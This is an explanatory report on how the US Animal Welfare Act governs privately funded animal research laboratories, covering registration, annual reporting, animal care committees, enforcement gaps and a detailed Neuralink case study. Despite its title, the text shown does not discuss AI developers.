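# Registration and Inspection of Private Animal Research Laboratories under the US Animal Welfare Act, and What It Suggests for AI Developers

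## What the Animal Welfare Act requires of research, and how it came about

The Animal Welfare Act (the Act) is the main US federal law on the treatment of animals in research, exhibition, transport and commercial breeding. Congress passed it in 1966. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), enforces it.

A private laboratory that experiments on animals the Act protects must register with APHIS. It must appoint an animal care committee, which approves experiments before they start and inspects the laboratory. Each year, the laboratory must report how many animals it held and used, and whether the work caused them pain. It must also admit government inspectors, who come unannounced. These duties apply to drug companies that pay for all their own experiments as well as to universities that rely on federal grants.

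Registration is less demanding than licensing. A zoo or dog dealer must pass an inspection to get the licence it needs. A laboratory only has to register with APHIS, and an inspection beforehand is optional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

### From stolen pets to laboratory oversight

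The Act was a response to pet theft. In the 1960s, thieves were taking dogs and cats from yards, and dealers were selling them to laboratories, often across state lines. In November 1965, *Sports Illustrated* reported on Pepper, a Dalmatian who disappeared from a family's yard in Pennsylvania and died in an experimental operation at a hospital in the Bronx. In January 1966, as the advocacy group Humane World for Animals recounts in an essay on the law's sixtieth anniversary, state troopers with a search warrant raided an animal dealer's property in White Hall, Maryland. *Life* magazine published photographs of skeletal dogs at a Maryland dealer's farm, the public wrote to Congress, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the Act on August 24, 1966.

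Under the first version, a laboratory counted as a research facility only if it used dogs or cats, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. In 1970 Congress extended the Act to laboratories using other warm-blooded animals and required them to report animal numbers every year. In 1985 it required each research facility to have an animal care committee. In 2002 it excluded rats, mice and birds bred for research from the statute's definition of "animal", though federal policy had already excluded rats and mice.

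Within twenty years, a law about pet theft became a law about what happens inside laboratories. The law still reflects its origin, most clearly in whom it covers, which depends partly on who buys and transports animals.

### Which laboratories the Act reaches

Section 2132(e) of title 7 of the U.S. Code leaves out elementary and secondary schools. Any other body or individual that does research or testing on live animals, or plans to, can be a research facility. It qualifies only if it also "purchases or transports live animals in commerce" or receives federal money for research.

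The word "or" brings privately funded companies under the Act. "Commerce" means trade or transport between a state and any place outside it and, since a 1976 amendment, also includes activity that affects such trade. A California company that orders rabbits from a Pennsylvania breeder has clearly bought live animals in commerce. A company that buys from a breeder across town may well have too, if the sale affects the interstate market. On the wording alone, a laboratory with no federal money could avoid coverage only by breeding every animal itself and never shipping one in commerce, which would be difficult for a research business.

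The Secretary of Agriculture may also exempt by regulation a facility that uses no live dogs or cats. The Secretary cannot exempt organizations whose main function is biomedical research or testing and which use substantial numbers of animals, so the exemption is of little use to a typical drug developer.

Two other systems oversee American animal research. The Public Health Service (PHS) Policy sets animal care rules for institutions that take the service's research money, so a biotechnology firm funded only by venture capital has no obligations under it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, administers the policy. AAALAC International, a private nonprofit, accredits animal research programmes that ask for it. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Rise for Animals v. Gary Washington* (2025), an applicant pays a fee and submits a written account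 of its practices, AAALAC representatives visit and recommend a status, and the institution then pays an annual fee to keep it. Most of AAALAC's funding comes from organizations engaged in the research it accredits.

Larry Carbone, a laboratory animal veterinarian, spent 18 years preparing reports for all three systems at a large university. Carbone's *Estimating mouse and rat use in American laboratories* (2021) describes what each system covers and how much outsiders can learn from it. The table below draws on that paper and the statute.

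| System | What brings a laboratory in | Rats and mice bred for research | Animal numbers open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act | Use of covered animals, plus commerce or federal research money | Outside | Yes, published each year |
| PHS Policy | Federal research money | Inside | Only by request, one institution at a time |
| AAALAC accreditation | The institution's own application | Inside | No, unless the institution releases them |

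An institution can leave the PHS Policy by giving up PHS funding, and AAALAC by no longer paying the fee. The Act stops applying only if the institution stops using covered animals, or stops both buying and transporting them. The Act is therefore the only one of the three that a privately funded laboratory cannot decline while continuing the same work.

A company that uses only purpose-bred rats and mice and takes no federal money falls outside both the Act and the PHS Policy, as the table shows. *Open Transparent Communication about Animals in Laboratories*, a review that argues for more public reporting, describes "entire businesses or colleges flying beneath the radar" as a result. Such a company may still seek accreditation voluntarily.

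### Which animals count

The Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and any other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary determines is used for research, for exhibition or as a pet. Fish, frogs and reptiles are not covered because they are cold-blooded. The Act also excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research, horses not used for research, and farm animals used for food or fibre or to improve feed, breeding or production. It therefore covers a pig used in a surgical experiment but not one used in a feeding trial.

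The exclusion of rodents is narrower than people tend to assume, and its limits have little to do with what an animal can feel. It applies only to the genera *Rattus* and *Mus*, so APHIS's species list for 2025 includes prairie voles, naked mole-rats and several kinds of deer mouse. It also depends on where the animal was born. Carbone points out that the Act covers a wild-caught house mouse but not its offspring born in the laboratory.

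Congress seems to have had some doubts about excluding rats, mice and birds. In the 2002 law, it also required the National Research Council to report within a year on the implications of covering them. The report was to estimate how many organizations used these animals, what the change would cost, and how much extra funding APHIS would need to maintain its oversight of other animals.

The 2002 wording excluded only birds bred for research, so all other birds became animals under the Act, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *USDA finalizes standards to include birds under Animal Welfare Act*. Yet APHIS took two decades to write standards for them. Its *Standards for Birds Not Bred for Use in Research* (2023) took effect on March 23, 2023, and applied to existing licensees and registrants from August of that year and to new ones from February 2024. Laboratories first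 had to report their birds for 2024, according to *U.S. Animal Use in Labs Drops Nearly 10% in 2024* by the National Anti-Vivisection Society, which campaigns to end animal research. The federal count now includes wild birds in field studies, such as sparrows, but still excludes birds bred for research, such as chickens from a research breeder.

### How many animals, and how many more

Laboratories reported 751,355 covered animals for fiscal 2025, according to APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2026). They held 121,381 of these without using them that year and used the other 630,000 or so in experiments, tests or teaching. Guinea pigs were the largest group at 125,169, followed by rabbits and then by monkeys and other primates at 106,430. There were also 60,984 birds and 42,026 dogs. Laboratories reported that 48,436 animals experienced pain or distress that was not relieved with drugs. The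 total number of animals was about 3 percent lower than the 775,297 given for fiscal 2024 in APHIS's *Annual Report Summary* (2025).

NAVS added up the individual reports for 2025 and got a higher figure, 830,136. The two counts nearly agree on dogs, cats, primates and rabbits, but differ on pigs, sheep, other farm animals and birds. Much of the difference probably comes from the USDA's own farm research laboratories. APHIS's *Research Facility Annual Usage Summary Report* explains that these laboratories report all their animals, including those the Act doesn't cover, which APHIS removes before publishing its figures.

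No comparable count exists for rats and mice, so Carbone estimated their number. He asked the 30 institutions with the most NIH funding for the rodent numbers they had reported to AAALAC. Sixteen supplied them, eleven under state public records laws and five voluntarily. Together they used 5,560,824 rats and mice and 39,024 covered animals in a year, so rats and mice made up 99.3 percent of the mammals. Carbone assumed the same share held nationally, applied it to the national total of 780,070 covered animals for 2017–18, and arrived at about 111.5 million rats and mice a year.

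The estimate's weak point is its sensitivity to the rodent share, *p*. The number of rodents equals the number of covered animals times *p*/(1 − *p*), so when *p* is close to 1, a small change in it changes the result a great deal. Carbone notes that raising *p* from 99.3 to 99.6 percent increases the total from 111 to 195 million, and gives a range of 21 to 195 million. The sample allows for a wider spread. The ratio of rodents to covered animals at one of the sixteen institutions would imply about 31 million nationwide, and the ratio at another would imply about 650 million.

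The paper drew objections on the day it appeared. Bailoo, Panicker and Bennett (2021), in *#FactCheckNeeded*, writing for Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, pointed out that sixteen institutions were under 2 percent of the 966 non-federal ones then registered. All sixteen were academic. Seven private facilities, by their count, held over a quarter of all covered animals in 2018, and nobody had checked whether companies use rodents in the same proportion. A veterinary drug firm might use many guinea pigs and fairly few mice. The National Association for Biomedical Research, which speaks for institutions that use animals, called the figure a huge overestimate, as reported in EARA's *US rodent numbers row*. (EARA is the European Animal Research Association.)

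Carbone had conceded part of this in the paper, noting that the sample leaves out industry and government laboratories and citing German figures in which rodents are 97.9 percent of the animals in basic research but only 76.3 percent in regulatory testing and routine production. Carbone also acknowledged there that the AAALAC numbers may include breeding animals and surplus young that never entered an experiment. In Salon's *A study that attempts to count the number of rodents* (2021), Carbone responded to the critics' own way of counting by saying that they too need some way to use the USDA's figures to estimate how many animals the Act leaves out.

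The critics have the stronger case about the total. An academic sample is weak evidence about companies, which hold a large part of the covered animals Carbone used to calculate it. Other estimates are far lower. The Merck Veterinary Manual gives 25 to 30 million mice and rats a year as of 2023, and *Fracture Healing Research*, a review of laboratory methods, gives 11 to 23 million research animals of all kinds. But the dispute matters little for oversight, because whichever estimate is closest, federal inspectors under the Act do not look at the great majority of animals in American laboratories. Even if the total were 11 million, the covered animals would be only about 7 percent of it.

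It is harder to say whether the exclusion also changes what scientists do. From personal experience alone, Carbone suspects that some administrators and researchers know that using more covered animals would bring more inspection, which they would prefer to avoid.

### Who enforces the Act, and against how many laboratories

Congress gave the Secretary of Agriculture the power to enforce the Act, and the Secretary delegated it to APHIS. Government veterinarians in the agency's Animal Care unit inspect laboratories, and APHIS has to publish their reports in a searchable database. Research is a small part of the unit's work, which also covers zoos, circuses, dog breeders and animal transporters. The unit oversaw about 17,500 licensees and registrants of all kinds in fiscal 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Kennel Club's *Current Animal Welfare Act* (2026),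 citing the USDA's budget request, gives a figure of close to 16,500 for 2025.

The USDA's Office of Inspector General audits how well APHIS inspects facilities and penalizes violations. Federal appeals courts hear challenges from facilities that APHIS has penalized. Advocacy groups also sue, usually arguing that the agency does too little, but they must first show standing, meaning an injury of their own that a court could remedy. The Fourth Circuit resolved the 2025 case on the question of standing.

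Counts of research facilities range from under 800 to more than 1,200, mainly because they measure different things. NAVS found 770 that reported keeping or using animals in 2025. Rise for Animals, a group that wants to end animal experiments, had found annual reports from 995 facilities for the same year by June 2026. Every registered facility has to file, so most of the roughly 225 additional facilities are probably laboratories that stayed registered but had no covered animals to report. Some may be federal laboratories, which also file reports. The CM Law Library Blog's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight* (2025) repeats a figure of "about 900" from the news service ScienceInsider. Bailoo and colleagues used a count of 966, which excludes federal laboratories.

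The Congressional Research Service's figure of more than 1,200 for fiscal 2024 counts unannounced inspections rather than facilities. One research facility can be inspected several times in a year, for instance when inspectors return to see whether it has corrected a problem. A fair reading for 2025 is that about 1,000 facilities were on file, and roughly three-quarters of them had animals covered by the Act.

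## Registration of a privately funded laboratory: Neuralink

Federal law requires every research facility to register with the Secretary of Agriculture (7 U.S.C. § 2136). A company registers by sending a form to APHIS, following the procedure in a federal regulation (9 C.F.R. § 2.30). The regulation's current wording comes from APHIS's *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (2021), a final rule that took effect on December 27, 2021.

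### How a laboratory registers

The laboratory fills in APHIS Form 7011A, and an official with legal authority to bind the parent organization signs it. On the registration forms, a laboratory mainly identifies itself by giving its name, address and contact details, its partners or officers, and its institutional official, who legally commits it to following the rules. There is no fee. A university registers as a single facility, even if only its medical school uses animals. Federal laboratories do not register.

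An unregistered laboratory must file the form at least 10 days before it uses, handles or transports covered animals. APHIS typically finishes registering a facility within 10 business days, or two calendar weeks. A laboratory that files on the last permitted day could therefore be ready to start before APHIS has processed the form. The rule does not clearly forbid starting then, since a laboratory registers by "completing and filing" the form.

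After that, the laboratory must write to APHIS within 10 days of any change in its name, address or ownership, or any other change that affects its status as a research facility. A switch from rabbits to monkeys does not require this notice. When commenters on the 2021 rule pointed this out, APHIS answered that it learns which species a laboratory uses from annual reports and inspections.

A laboratory that permanently stops animal work can ask APHIS to cancel its registration. APHIS can also cancel the registration itself if it has sufficient evidence that the laboratory no longer operates as a research facility, for instance because it has filed no annual report and has not answered repeated letters and calls. Until 2021, laboratories that had gone at least two years without animals could have "inactive" status, but they still had to file reports. Now a laboratory is either registered or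 unregistered, and one that registers again can keep its old registration number.

### The annual report

Every registered facility reports to APHIS by December 1 on the federal fiscal year that ended on September 30. It lists its covered animals by species and sorts them into four columns:

- animals it held or bred but did not use;
- animals it used without pain or distress, or with no more than a slight, momentary amount;
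- animals whose pain or distress it relieved with drugs;
- animals whose pain or distress it did not relieve, because the drugs would have interfered with the experiment.

The facility must explain every entry in the last column. It must also give assurances that its researchers considered alternatives to painful procedures and that it followed the Act's standards. It must attach a summary of any exceptions its animal care committee approved. The public can read these reports in APHIS's *USDA Animal Care Search Tool*, which also contains the inspection reports.

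A company's annual report has no separate column for deaths, so it doesn't show how many animals the company killed. If surgeons operate on a pig under full anaesthesia and kill it before it wakes, the pig belongs in the column for animals whose pain was relieved, along with pigs that recovered from surgery.

### Why a registration is weaker than a licence

Section 2149 of title 7 allows the Secretary to suspend or revoke the licences of dealers, exhibitors and auction operators who break the Act. This power does not cover research facilities, for which the section provides fines and orders to stop a violation.

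Under the registration rule, APHIS can cancel a registration only if the facility requests it or there is evidence that the facility has closed or stopped using animals, so no number of citations puts a laboratory's registration at risk. One commenter worried that laboratories with poor records might cancel and re-register to avoid citations, and suggested charging them a fee for doing so. APHIS replied that the Act does not mention a registration fee and that citations would still stand after a cancellation, because "enforcement is a process distinct from registration."

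Registration mainly lets APHIS know that the laboratory exists, where it is and who is responsible for it, so that APHIS can send inspectors there. The Act requires any research facility to run a committee and admit inspectors, so a laboratory that fails to register breaks the law and still has its other obligations.

### What changed in 2021, and who objected

Until 2021, a facility had to update its registration every three years, and its committee had to review each ongoing experiment at least once a year. APHIS ended both requirements. Congress had directed NIH, the USDA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 to look for duplicated or inconsistent rules on laboratory animals and consider removing them. APHIS published its proposal in September 2020, received 61 comments and adopted it with minor wording changes.

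APHIS argued that the update form, due every three years, only repeated what laboratories already had to report in change notices and annual reports. One commenter asked for data, suggesting that laboratories might be missing the 10-day deadline for change notices and using the form to catch up. APHIS answered that its records showed "consistent and substantial compliance" but gave no figures, so it did not resolve the objection. It estimated the savings at about $80,000 a year for all facilities together, plus $11,000 from no longer requiring a chief executive or institutional official to sign the annual report. Across roughly 1,000 facilities, that is only around $90 each.

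The change to committee review drew more criticism. In place of the yearly check, the committee now carries out a "complete review" at least every three years. Commenters said that three years was too long, that better alternatives to animals might go unnoticed in the meantime, and that government auditors had already found committees monitoring experiments badly. APHIS responded that the yearly check had amounted to asking whether anything significant had changed, and researchers must get the committee's approval for significant changes anyway. Committees would still inspect the premises and review the whole animal programme every six months. In a complete review, the researcher has to justify the whole experiment again as if it were new.

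How good that answer is depends on who pays for the research. Laboratories with Public Health Service money were already doing complete reviews every three years, so the rule only removed their yearly check. Privately funded laboratories had no such duty, and APHIS pointed out that their experiments could continue indefinitely without anyone reconsidering the design. For a company funded by venture capital, the 2021 rule therefore replaced a light yearly check with a complete review every three years.

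### Neuralink's move from a university to its own laboratory

Neuralink is a privately financed company, founded by Elon Musk and launched in 2016, that develops a brain implant meant to let paralysed people control computers. NIH once offered it funding and guidance, but Neuralink was not interested because Musk wanted to avoid public oversight and what he saw as bureaucratic hurdles, according to Reuters' *At Musk’s brain-chip startup, animal-testing panel is rife with potential conflicts* (2023).

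That kept the company outside the PHS Policy but not outside the Act, since it experiments on monkeys, pigs and sheep.

Neuralink at first worked through a laboratory at the University of California, Davis, paying the university more than $1.9 million between September 2017 and December 2020 for experiments at its primate centre. The university's committee approved the work, and Neuralink's surgeons took part. The partnership later soured, and one current and one former employee told Reuters that the company found the university slow and bureaucratic. Neuralink said in a February 2022 statement that it had opened its own 6,000-square-foot animal facility in 2020 after consulting local USDA inspectors.

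Neuralink must have registered by about September 1, 2020, the date of the first routine inspection listed in BreederCheck's *Neuralink*, a page compiled from USDA data. Its registration number is 93-R-0586. Rise for Animals' *Neuralink [Del Valle, TX]* lists the same number for a second site, in Del Valle, Texas, so a company can add a laboratory in another state without registering again. Neuralink also obtained AAALAC accreditation, though Rise for Animals' *Neuralink* lists only the California site as accredited.

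### The surgical glue

The first formal complaint concerned the years at Davis. The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, a nonprofit that campaigns against animal experiments, had obtained the university's records under California's open records law. In February 2022 it sent APHIS a letter, *Violations of the Animal Welfare Act at University of California, Davis*, about an experiment that used at least 23 rhesus macaques.

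The letter's clearest allegation was about BioGlue, a surgical adhesive. On August 19, 2019, a surgeon placing electrodes in a monkey's brain was worried about the gap between two implants and filled it with BioGlue. The protocol, the written plan the committee had approved, did not include BioGlue, and nobody noted its use in the surgical record. A post-mortem examination found the adhesive on the surface of the brain. The letter also described a monkey that was vomiting and close to collapse when staff killed it in September 2018, three days after surgery. Pathologists found BioGlue "covering and compressing a large area" of the left side of its brain. Apparently no one had reported that case to the committee.

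Both the university and Neuralink were registered by then, and the group asked APHIS to investigate both. The monkeys had belonged to each at different times, and staff from both had worked on the animals, so the group argued that responsibility overlapped.

Neuralink replied that the accusations came from people who oppose all animal research. By its account, staff killed two monkeys at planned end dates and six more on the advice of the university's veterinarians. Four of the six had suspected infections, one had a loose implant connection, and one had a surgical complication involving BioGlue, which the company noted was FDA-approved. FDA approval does not address the complaint, because the Act prohibits using a substance that is not in an experiment's approved protocol, even if the FDA has approved it. UC Davis said its committee had ordered changes in training and protocols after an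 incident.

APHIS issued no citation for the 2019 case. In a July 2023 letter to Congressman Earl Blumenauer, Agriculture Secretary Thomas Vilsack explained that the company had reported and corrected the incident, which spared it a citation under the policy of the time (Taylor, 2023, *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm*, Reuters). APHIS agreed to drop the policy in 2021 to settle a lawsuit, according to the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine. Vilsack's letter did not address the 2018 case, as the group complained in *Elon Musk Company Neuralink Given Free Pass for Animal Welfare Act Violations*.

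So Neuralink's clean record omits at least one known departure from a protocol, and no one could have learned of it from APHIS's database for those years.

### Deaths, haste and what counts as a violation

In December 2022 the criticism came from inside the company. Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink faces federal probe, employee backlash over animal tests* (2022) drew on dozens of company documents and interviews with more than 20 current and former employees, and reported that Neuralink had killed about 1,500 animals since 2018, including more than 280 sheep, pigs and monkeys. The total was a rough estimate because the company kept no precise count. Most of the other 1,200 or so were probably rats and mice, which the Act would not have protected.

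Employees said many of the deaths were unnecessary and blamed pressure from Musk, who had written to staff that "we are simply not moving fast enough." Reuters identified four experiments, on 86 pigs and two monkeys, that human error had spoiled. In 2021 staff put implants of the wrong size into 25 of the 60 pigs in one study. The company repeated the experiment with 36 sheep, and all the pigs and sheep were killed afterwards. In two other operations, surgeons attached the device to the wrong vertebra of a pig. Five people said they had raised concerns internally. They wanted the company to test one element at a time and draw conclusions before starting the next experiment.

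It is far from clear that any of this was illegal. The Act sets no limit on how many animals a company may use or kill. Its rules require a researcher to justify the species and number of animals to the committee, to limit pain to what the research makes unavoidable, and to use qualified staff. If the committee approves an experiment that kills 60 pigs, and then a repeat that kills 36 more, all of those deaths comply with the law as long as staff follow the protocol.

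It is harder to say whether the botched operations violated the Act. An inspector might treat surgery on the wrong vertebra as a departure from the protocol, or as evidence that the surgeon was poorly trained. But the Act does not prohibit haste, or wasting animals on a badly prepared study that the committee had approved. The Neuralink scientist who warned colleagues that the wrong-sized implants could be a "red flag" was concerned about how the FDA's reviewers would see the data.

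Reuters reported that Synchron, a rival working on a less ambitious implant, had killed about 80 sheep and won permission for human trials in 2021. This suggests that the number of animals Neuralink killed was partly a choice, but the two devices differ too much for the comparison to prove much.

### A committee of employees

The committee's decisions matter a great deal if animal deaths are lawful in experiments it has approved. In late 2022, 19 of Neuralink's 22 committee members were company employees, according to a company document that Reuters saw. The chair ran the company's animal care programme, and several members worked under the chair in their ordinary jobs. Three sources said the committee had let the company speed up its experiments, as Musk wanted.

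Four days after that report, Neuralink published a defence, *The Role of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2023). It argued that its employees understood the science better than an outside contractor would, and that a contractor also has a reason to please the client. It said the committee had 10 voting members and 7 alternates. Two of the voting members, a special education teacher and a web developer, had no other tie to the company. Members named on a protocol could not vote on it. All full-time employees held shares, which the company called typical.

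Neuralink also released the committee's first decisions on the 44 new protocols it considered at full meetings from 2020 to 2023. The committee approved 17 as submitted, required changes to 17, and postponed or did not approve 10. Sending back or holding up 27 of the 44 indicates some scrutiny, but the figures do not show how many of those 27 went ahead later, or whether members ever objected to the pace of the experiments.

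The USDA told Reuters that it had found no conflicts of interest on the committee in 10 inspections. Its rule bars members from voting on an activity in which they have a "conflicting interest", but former officials said the agency seldom applies this to anyone except a member who runs the experiment. NIH has a much stricter rule for projects it funds, under which nobody who receives income or stock from a research sponsor may vote on that sponsor's animal experiments. Because Neuralink had no NIH funding, it could let shareholders vote on the company's own experiments, although it still had a committee and inspections.

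According to the same report, a federal official said that when inspectors came in January 2023, Neuralink did not tell them how closely other members were connected to the chair, and that they would probably have looked harder if it had.

### What APHIS and the FDA found

In his letter, Vilsack called the January 2023 visits to Neuralink's two sites a "focused" inspection in response to a complaint, and reported no breaches. BreederCheck labels the same visits "routine". The difference matters because a focused inspection covers only part of a facility.

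BreederCheck lists 15 inspections of Neuralink between September 2020 and February 2026, with no violations. Ten of the inspections took place before May 2023, which matches the number the USDA gave Reuters.

According to company records that Reuters reviewed, Neuralink killed about 250 sheep, pigs and primates in 2021 and 2022. Inspectors visited seven times in those two years and never recorded more than 30 animals at a visit. They saw only a small share of the animals that passed through the laboratory and had to rely on the company's own paperwork for the rest.

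The FDA inspected Neuralink for a different reason, to check whether the animal data behind the company's application for human trials was reliable. It had rejected the first version of that application. Its inspectors visited the California laboratory in mid-June 2023, a few weeks after the agency had allowed a first human study, and found quality control problems. They found none in Texas, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA flagged animal testing issues at Neuralink lab last year*. Silicon UK's *Musk’s Neuralink Animal Lab Cited For ‘Objectionable Conditions’* reported that the FDA later told Blumenauer the problems concerned documentation and called for voluntary fixes but no regulatory action.

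APHIS had inspected the same laboratory five months earlier and recorded no problems. The two results are compatible, because APHIS checks compliance with animal care rules and the FDA was checking the quality of records. Even so, poor records of animal experiments should matter to APHIS, because its inspectors depend on records.

### The inspector general's investigation

In 2022 a federal prosecutor in California passed the BioGlue complaint to the USDA's inspector general, who opened an investigation into possible violations of the Act. One source told Reuters that the investigation concerned the treatment of animals at Neuralink's own facilities. Delcianna Winders, a law professor and critic of animal testing, called the investigation "very unusual", because the office had mostly used the Act against dog fighting and cockfighting. The inspector general and the Justice Department were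 also looking into how well the USDA enforced the Act, at Neuralink and elsewhere.

The office appears to have published no findings on the company. In January 2025 the White House dismissed the inspector general, Phyllis Fong, and security agents escorted her out when she refused to leave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-USDA inspector general escorted out of her office after defying White House* (2025). Her dismissal looks more like part of a general purge than a favour to one company, because the White House removed more than a dozen inspectors general at once, though the timing attracted suspicion because Musk was then a close adviser to President Trump. Fong's successor, John Walk, took office on January 5, 2026, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *John Walk Sworn In as Inspector General* (2026).

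In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved its first pivotal trial, the large study that normally comes before an application to sell a device (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). More than 30 people had taken part in its earlier studies. Neuralink continues its animal work under the same registration. At the latest listed inspection, on February 3, 2026, APHIS recorded 16 animals and no violations.

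## The 1985 amendment and the committees inside laboratories

Before 1985 the Act's standards dealt mainly with housing, feeding, transport and veterinary care, and barely covered experiments. A laboratory's own veterinarian decided when pain-relieving drugs were appropriate, and once a year the laboratory had to show that it followed professional standards. In December 1985 Congress set rules for the experiments themselves and required each laboratory to appoint a committee to apply them.

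### Silver Spring and the laws of 1985

In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), volunteered at the Institute for Behavioral Research in Silver Spring, Maryland. The neuroscientist Edward Taub kept 17 wild-born macaques there and had cut the nerves that carry feeling from some of their limbs, to learn whether they could use the limbs again. Pacheco photographed the monkeys and their cages and went to the police, who made the first police raid on an American laboratory. Prosecutors charged Taub with 17 counts of cruelty and six of failing to provide adequate veterinary care. A court convicted him on six counts. At a second trial in 1982, a jury acquitted him on five of those counts and convicted him on one. Maryland's highest court overturned that conviction in 1983, holding that the state's cruelty law did not cover this kind of federally funded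 research. Taub's work later led to a therapy that helps stroke patients move paralysed limbs.

Exposés of other federally funded laboratories added to the public concern, as Hansen, Goodman and Chandna recount in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (2012). Congress then passed two laws in under five weeks. The first, the *Health Research Extension Act of 1985* (reproduced by the Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare), directed NIH to write guidelines for animal research and provided for animal care committees with at least one outside member. The second amended the Animal Welfare Act, so it also covered privately funded companies. It began as a Senate amendment called the "Improved Standards for Laboratory Animals Act", according to the U.S. Congress' *1985 Amendments House Conference Report 99-447* (1985), and became law as part of a farm bill.

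Congress gave its reasons in four findings, which are more favorable to research than the scandal might suggest. It found that animals were instrumental in developing cures, and that for some purposes, methods without animals were faster, cheaper and more accurate. It also found that avoiding duplicate experiments would save federal money, and that answering public concern about laboratory animals would help research continue.

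### What the amendment added

Section 2143 of the U.S. Code now requires standards that minimize pain and distress during experiments. A researcher must consider alternatives to any procedure likely to cause pain, and must consult a veterinarian when planning one. Nobody may give an animal a paralysing drug without anaesthesia. A researcher may withhold pain relief if the science requires it, but only for as long as necessary. An animal may have only one major operation from which it recovers, unless there is a scientific need for another or the Secretary allows it.

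The amendment also required exercise for dogs and surroundings that support the psychological well-being of primates. Laboratories had to train their staff, and the National Agricultural Library had to set up an information service to help researchers find alternatives and avoid repeating experiments. If a project still broke the standards after a warning, the federal agency funding it had to suspend or end its support. This penalty doesn't affect companies without federal funding, so for them the committee is the most important part of the amendment.

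### Who sits on the committee

The detailed rule is section 2.31 of title 9 in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*. The laboratory's chief executive appoints the committee, which needs at least three members:

- a chair;
- a veterinarian with training or experience in laboratory animal medicine, who has responsibility for the laboratory's animal work;
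- an outside member, who has no other tie to the laboratory and no close relative with one, and who is there to represent the community's interest in how animals are treated.

If the committee has more than three members, no more than three can come from the same administrative unit. There is no limit on how many members can be company employees. The outside member has a third of the votes on a committee of three, but a company can expand the committee to 20 and still have only one outsider. This is how Neuralink could fill nearly all the places with its own staff. The PHS Policy is slightly stricter. It requires at least five members, including one who works mainly in a nonscientific field such as law or ethics.

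Under the rule, the committee acts "as an agent of the research facility", so it works for the laboratory, not the government. The rule sets no term of office, so a chief executive who dislikes a committee's decisions could presumably appoint different members. However, a separate rule forbids reprisals against members who report violations.

### How a committee approves an experiment

Suppose a company wants to test a bone screw in 20 rabbits. The researcher writes a protocol that gives the species and number of animals, the reasons for both, a complete description of what will happen to the rabbits, the steps to limit their pain, and any method of killing them. Because the surgery would cause more than slight pain, the researcher must also plan it with a veterinarian and describe in writing how they searched for alternatives, including the sources they used. They also assure in writing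 that the work does not unnecessarily duplicate earlier experiments.

Every committee member receives a list of the proposed experiments and can read the protocols. Any member can require the full committee to review the rabbit study, in which case approval takes a majority vote at a meeting. If nobody does, the chair picks one qualified member to review it. That member alone can approve the study, ask for changes or pass it to the full committee. Only the full committee can reject it, and it must meet to do so.

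Most American research institutions now allow approval by a single committee member, according to Pippin, Bailey and colleagues in *Institutional animal care and use committees* (2025). Their paper reviews earlier literature. One co-author, Neal Barnard, founded the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which filed the Neuralink complaint. Pippin, Bailey and colleagues also point out that a researcher must consider alternatives but doesn't have to use them, and that the committee doesn't have to check the assurance about duplication. In the European Union, researchers must use an alternative if there is one, and must weigh the harm to animals against the expected benefit.

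The committee does have one strong power over management. Company officials cannot approve an experiment that the committee has not approved, although they can block one that it has. The committee must also review significant changes before they happen, in addition to the complete reviews that APHIS introduced in 2021.

### Inspections, dissent and suspension

At least every six months, the committee reviews the whole animal programme and inspects all the places where the laboratory keeps or studies animals, apart from wild habitats. Two members can carry out an inspection, but they cannot exclude any other member who wants to take part. A majority of the committee signs the report, which must include any minority views, so an outside member who is always outvoted can still record an objection that an APHIS inspector can read. The laboratory must keep these reports for at least three years.

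Each deficiency in the report needs a plan and dates for correction. The committee must also separate minor deficiencies from significant ones, which threaten or may threaten an animal's health or safety. If a significant deficiency remains after the laboratory's own deadline, the committee has 15 business days to tell APHIS and any federal agency paying for the work. The statute's wording is stricter, since it calls for a report of any uncorrected deficiency. Under the rule, the committee and the company's own institutional official decide which deficiencies are significant.

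This arrangement rewards laboratories for fixing problems quickly. It also means APHIS may never learn of a serious problem that the laboratory corrected on time, unless an inspector reads the file.

The committee must also review complaints from the public and reports of violations from staff. If researchers depart from the protocol, the committee can suspend the experiment by majority vote at a meeting. The institutional official must then take corrective action and explain it to APHIS. The suspension provision gives members no clear power to stop an approved experiment they have come to think was a bad idea if the researchers are following the protocol.

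### Two protections for researchers and companies

Researchers and companies had reason to fear both federal control of science and leaks. The law protects them against each.

The first protection is that the Secretary of Agriculture may not issue rules about how a laboratory designs its research. The Secretary may regulate how the laboratory carries out the research only on the points that Congress listed, such as pain relief and care after surgery. An APHIS inspector also cannot interrupt an experiment during an inspection. The ban on federal rules about the design or performance of research is older than the committees, and Congress kept it in 1985 while adding exceptions.

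APHIS's rule applies a similar limit to the committee, which may not "prescribe methods or set standards" for the design or conduct of research. In the rabbit example, the committee can refuse to approve 20 animals if the researcher has not justified the number. It is much less clear whether the committee can refuse because it finds the research question uninteresting. The line between reviewing animal use and judging research design is hard to draw in practice, since a badly designed experiment wastes animals.

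The second protection, in section 2157 of the U.S. Code, bars committee members from releasing confidential information about the laboratory, including its trade secrets, processes, "style of work" and finances, or using it for their own benefit. The penalty is removal from the committee, a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in prison. For a wilful violation, the maximum fine rises to $10,000 and the maximum prison term to three years. The laboratory can also sue the member for its losses and legal costs. Under another provision, the Act does not require a laboratory to reveal trade secrets to the committee during an inspection.

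These penalties are severe compared with those the laboratory risks, which are a fine and an order to stop the violation. They make it easier for a company to show an outsider its unreleased products. But section 2157 has no express exception for a member who wants to warn the public about mistreatment, and an unpaid community member might well stay quiet rather than risk a court ruling against them.

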